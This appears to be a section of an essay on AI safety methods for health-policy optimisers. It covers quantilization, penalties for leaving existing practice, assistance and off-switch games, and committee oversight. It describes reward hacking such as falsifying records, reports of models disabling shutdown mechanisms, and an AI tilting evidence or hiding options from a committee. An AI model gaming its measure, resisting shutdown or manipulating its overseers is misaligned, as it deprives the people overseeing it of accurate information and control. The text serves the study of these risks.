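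Suppose there are a million equally likely policies, one of them catastrophic. If the catastrophic policy has the highest score, a maximizer will certainly choose it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1%, which contains 10,000 policies, has a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it. In general, picking at random from the top fraction q makes a policy at most 1/q times as likely as it was among ordinary policies.

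This bound is useful only if harmful policies are already rare. If 5% of ordinary policies involve falsified records and those policies score highest, they can make up the entire top 1%. Evidence from China and Russia suggests that gaming can be at least that common. Quantilization therefore protects much better against extinction or mass replacement, which officials almost never attempt, than against relabelling and selection.

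Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the guarantee in terms of average harm. If ordinary policies do an average of k units of harm that the measure doesn't count, the quantilizer's policies do an average of at most k/q. The next table assumes k is 10 QALYs and uses invented figures for the measured gain.

| Choose from | Average measured gain | Most hidden harm | Guaranteed true gain |
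|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary policies | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Top 10% | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Top 1% | 400 | 1,000 | −600 |

Making a quantilizer more selective raises the measured gain, but the possible harm can rise faster. Its guarantee also assumes a limit to the good that the measure misses. A day centre that eases loneliness might add few QALYs, so a quantilizer would tend to drop it. Carey shows that if the benefits and harms the measure misses are both unlimited, only imitating ordinary practice offers any guarantee.

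Carey also tested the method on three simple games with faulty scores. In all three, quantilizers did better than programs that maximized the faulty score, but they did clearly better than plain imitation in only one. Many health decisions are tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, and a related post, *when to use quantilization*, says the method suits such tasks.

The bound weakens when a quantilizer makes repeated decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three bad decisions in a row and an official makes each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the chance of disaster is 1 in a billion. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% each time could make each bad decision 100 times as likely, raising the chance of disaster to as much as 1 in 1,000. Choosing once from complete long-term plans would restore the original bound, but there is no set of a million ordinary ten-year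 health plans to choose from.

Another weakness, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), is that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the new programs it builds quantilizers too. MIRI suggests that it would avoid handing decisions to a maximizer if doing so counted as bizarre. Doing so might not count as bizarre in health care, where officials already hand some decisions to formulas, including the one that allocates livers.

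### Penalties for leaving existing practice

Laidlaw and colleagues let the program search freely but penalize it for moving away from existing practice:

score = measure − λ × distance

The distance depends on how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the new policy and under existing practice. Suppose patients now have dangerously low blood sugar 1% of the time. Counting only this change, a policy that raised the figure to 10% would have a distance of 0.9, and one that raised it to 50% would have a distance of 4.9. If a policy led to a situation that never occurs in existing practice, its distance would be infinite.

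The penalty, λ, is larger when the measure is less closely correlated with the true objective. The policy at a distance of 0.9 is sure to improve the true objective if it raises the measure by more than about 0.4 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.9, or about 0.8 when the correlation is 0.5. In the epidemic simulator, the best version of the penalty prevented reward hacking, but the policy trained with it scored −10.2, much closer to the ordinary policy's −12.3 than to the −2.7 from training on the true objective.

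According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, this guarantee is weak in the worst case. The paper's method trains the program against the worst true objective that fits the known correlation, which gave better worst-case results in its experiments. But a correlation observed in existing practice gives no information about situations that never occur in that practice. An infinite penalty for such situations would rule out a world without people, but it would also have ruled out eradicating smallpox.

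The cost is greatest where existing practice is bad. Imagine a country where many infants die, with these options and invented numbers:

| Plan | Measured gain | Distance | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 1.5 | Score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Record infant deaths as stillbirths | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Build a vaccination service | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | −1 | −11 |
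| Let only the healthiest couples have children | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 | −15 |

The optimizer controls births under a weak penalty, falsifies records under a moderate one, and changes nothing under a strong one. No value of λ leads it to vaccinate. Changing a form departs much less from existing practice than building a health service does, so a penalty of this kind can favour falsifying records over improving health.

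Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, found a similar problem in four simple games. They checked whether any strength of penalty would rank the best policy above both the existing policy and the one that gamed the score. They tried two kinds of policy and two kinds of distance in each game, and in 9 of the 16 combinations, no penalty strength worked in any of ten runs.

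Their alternative checks each new experience before the program learns from it. The program predicts how it would behave with and without that experience, then scores both predictions by what it currently values. If learning from the experience would lower the score, the program discards it. Across seven simulated tasks, this did about as well as training on the true reward. It could help with relabelling, since a program that had learned to value living patients might reject a trick that only changed the records. However, the program needs early data free of gaming, and the check would miss a fault the program had already learned to value, so it would not protect goods that the health measure had always omitted.

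Keeping an optimizer close to existing practice can also fail when the health measure is wrong about options close to that practice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, where the original behaviour has an average true reward of 0.31. An optimizer restricted to stay close to that behaviour raises the true reward to 0.60 with one faulty proxy but lowers it to 0.04 with another, even though its score on the second proxy reaches 0.87.

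### Uncertainty about the objective

The methods above still treat the measure as the goal. In an *assistance game*, the program's goal is to give people what they want, but it has no exact description of what that is. A rise in QALYs is then only evidence that the program is succeeding.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains why such a program might accept correction. We can apply its numbers to a plan to merge two hospitals. The program estimates that the plan's value to the public is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so going ahead without asking has an expected value of 10. If the program asks first, people will reject the plan whenever its value is negative. The chance that they accept it is 60%, and its average value when they do is 30, so asking first has an expected value of 18.

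The advantage of asking shrinks as the program becomes more confident. If its estimates of the value range from −10 to 90, going ahead is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so even a small loss from asking would make going ahead the better choice. Neth also points out that the program might mistake a yes for a no, or the reverse. With these numbers, if it did so more than about 1.2% of the time, going ahead without asking would be better.

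A program can also have a reason not to ask before acting if it has information that people lack. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, shows this with a program that writes code to delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the program has information about which system its code suits. Code for the old system is fairly harmless on the new one, but code for the new system can crash a computer running the old one. Always asking has an expected value of 1. Running old-system code at once and asking only about new-system code has an expected value of 1.75, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares the program's goal. Giving the user more information can even make the program ask less often.

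Another objection is that people may not have a consistent set of preferences to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if some values cannot be compared, the "true utility function" that assistance games try to estimate does not exist. Benavoli and colleagues show what can go wrong in practice. Someone who cannot compare curing one person's paralysis with saving another person's life may give different answers each time an interviewer makes her choose. The program would then model her as irrational, which can weaken its incentive to defer to her. They recommend letting people answer that two options are incomparable, which the surveys behind QALY weights usually do not allow.

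Recent theory has advanced on how an assistant can learn what people want and when it would accept correction. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to cooperate when only the person knows the goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would treat a shutdown request as a warning that continuing could be harmful, so many such agents would want to shut down. This is encouraging if developers can build such agents. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

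Eckersley's version builds uncertainty into the ranking of outcomes. A program might assign a 70% probability to one outcome being better than another, and act only if its preferred option is ahead by a large enough margin. Otherwise it would request supervision. Eckersley proves that when n principles form a cycle, the program must assign at least one of them a probability of at least 1/n of being violated, which is 25% for the four principles in the earlier population example. A program that required 90% confidence before acting on a comparison would therefore have to request supervision on at least one of the four.

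Uncertainty could help with all five tests, because people can object to false records as well as to extinction. But they can object only if they learn what the program is doing, and future people cannot object at all. Eckersley notes that learning from the preferences of people alive today may already favour a person-affecting view. It might also be easier for the program to change what people want than to provide it.

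### Committees that use the measure as evidence

NICE's committees weigh cost per QALY against other evidence, and WHO's framework treated average health as one of four aims. Murray and colleagues described several uses of health measures as "informing debates", which leaves the decision to people. Leaving it to people helps protect things nobody measured, because a committee member can object to locking people indoors even if no indicator covers liberty. This safeguard can fail even without AI, as it did in 2000, when WHO combined its aims into a single score with fixed weights and used it to rank countries.

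An AI system that prepares the evidence for a decision can influence it without having the power to make it. Suppose a drug costs £42,000 per QALY, and the system chooses the most favourable reasonable value for each of five assumptions. If each choice raises the estimated gain by 5%, the combined estimate rises by 28% and the cost falls to about £33,000 per QALY, which is within NICE's standard range. A committee that examined each assumption separately might find nothing wrong.

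The system could also choose which options the committee sees. If it searched 100,000 policies and presented the five with the most QALYs, the committee would judge only those five. A system rewarded whenever the committee agreed with it would have a further incentive to leave out facts that might make the committee refuse. Eckersley warns particularly about decision tools that people are too slow to question.

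Committees already face a milder version of this problem, because drug companies prepare much of the evidence NICE uses. Independent academic groups check the companies' models. The same approach could work for AI, but the check would be weaker if the academics used the same AI system as the company. They would need to see the original data and be able to rebuild the calculation themselves. They should also be able to add options the system left out.

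Garber and colleagues prove that an AI system can always defer without loss to a rational person who knows everything relevant that it knows. A committee is therefore a better safeguard when it can check the evidence thoroughly, which takes time. A system that redesigned a whole health service would make far more decisions than the 70 or so that NICE makes each year, and a committee that approved thousands at once would exercise very little judgement.
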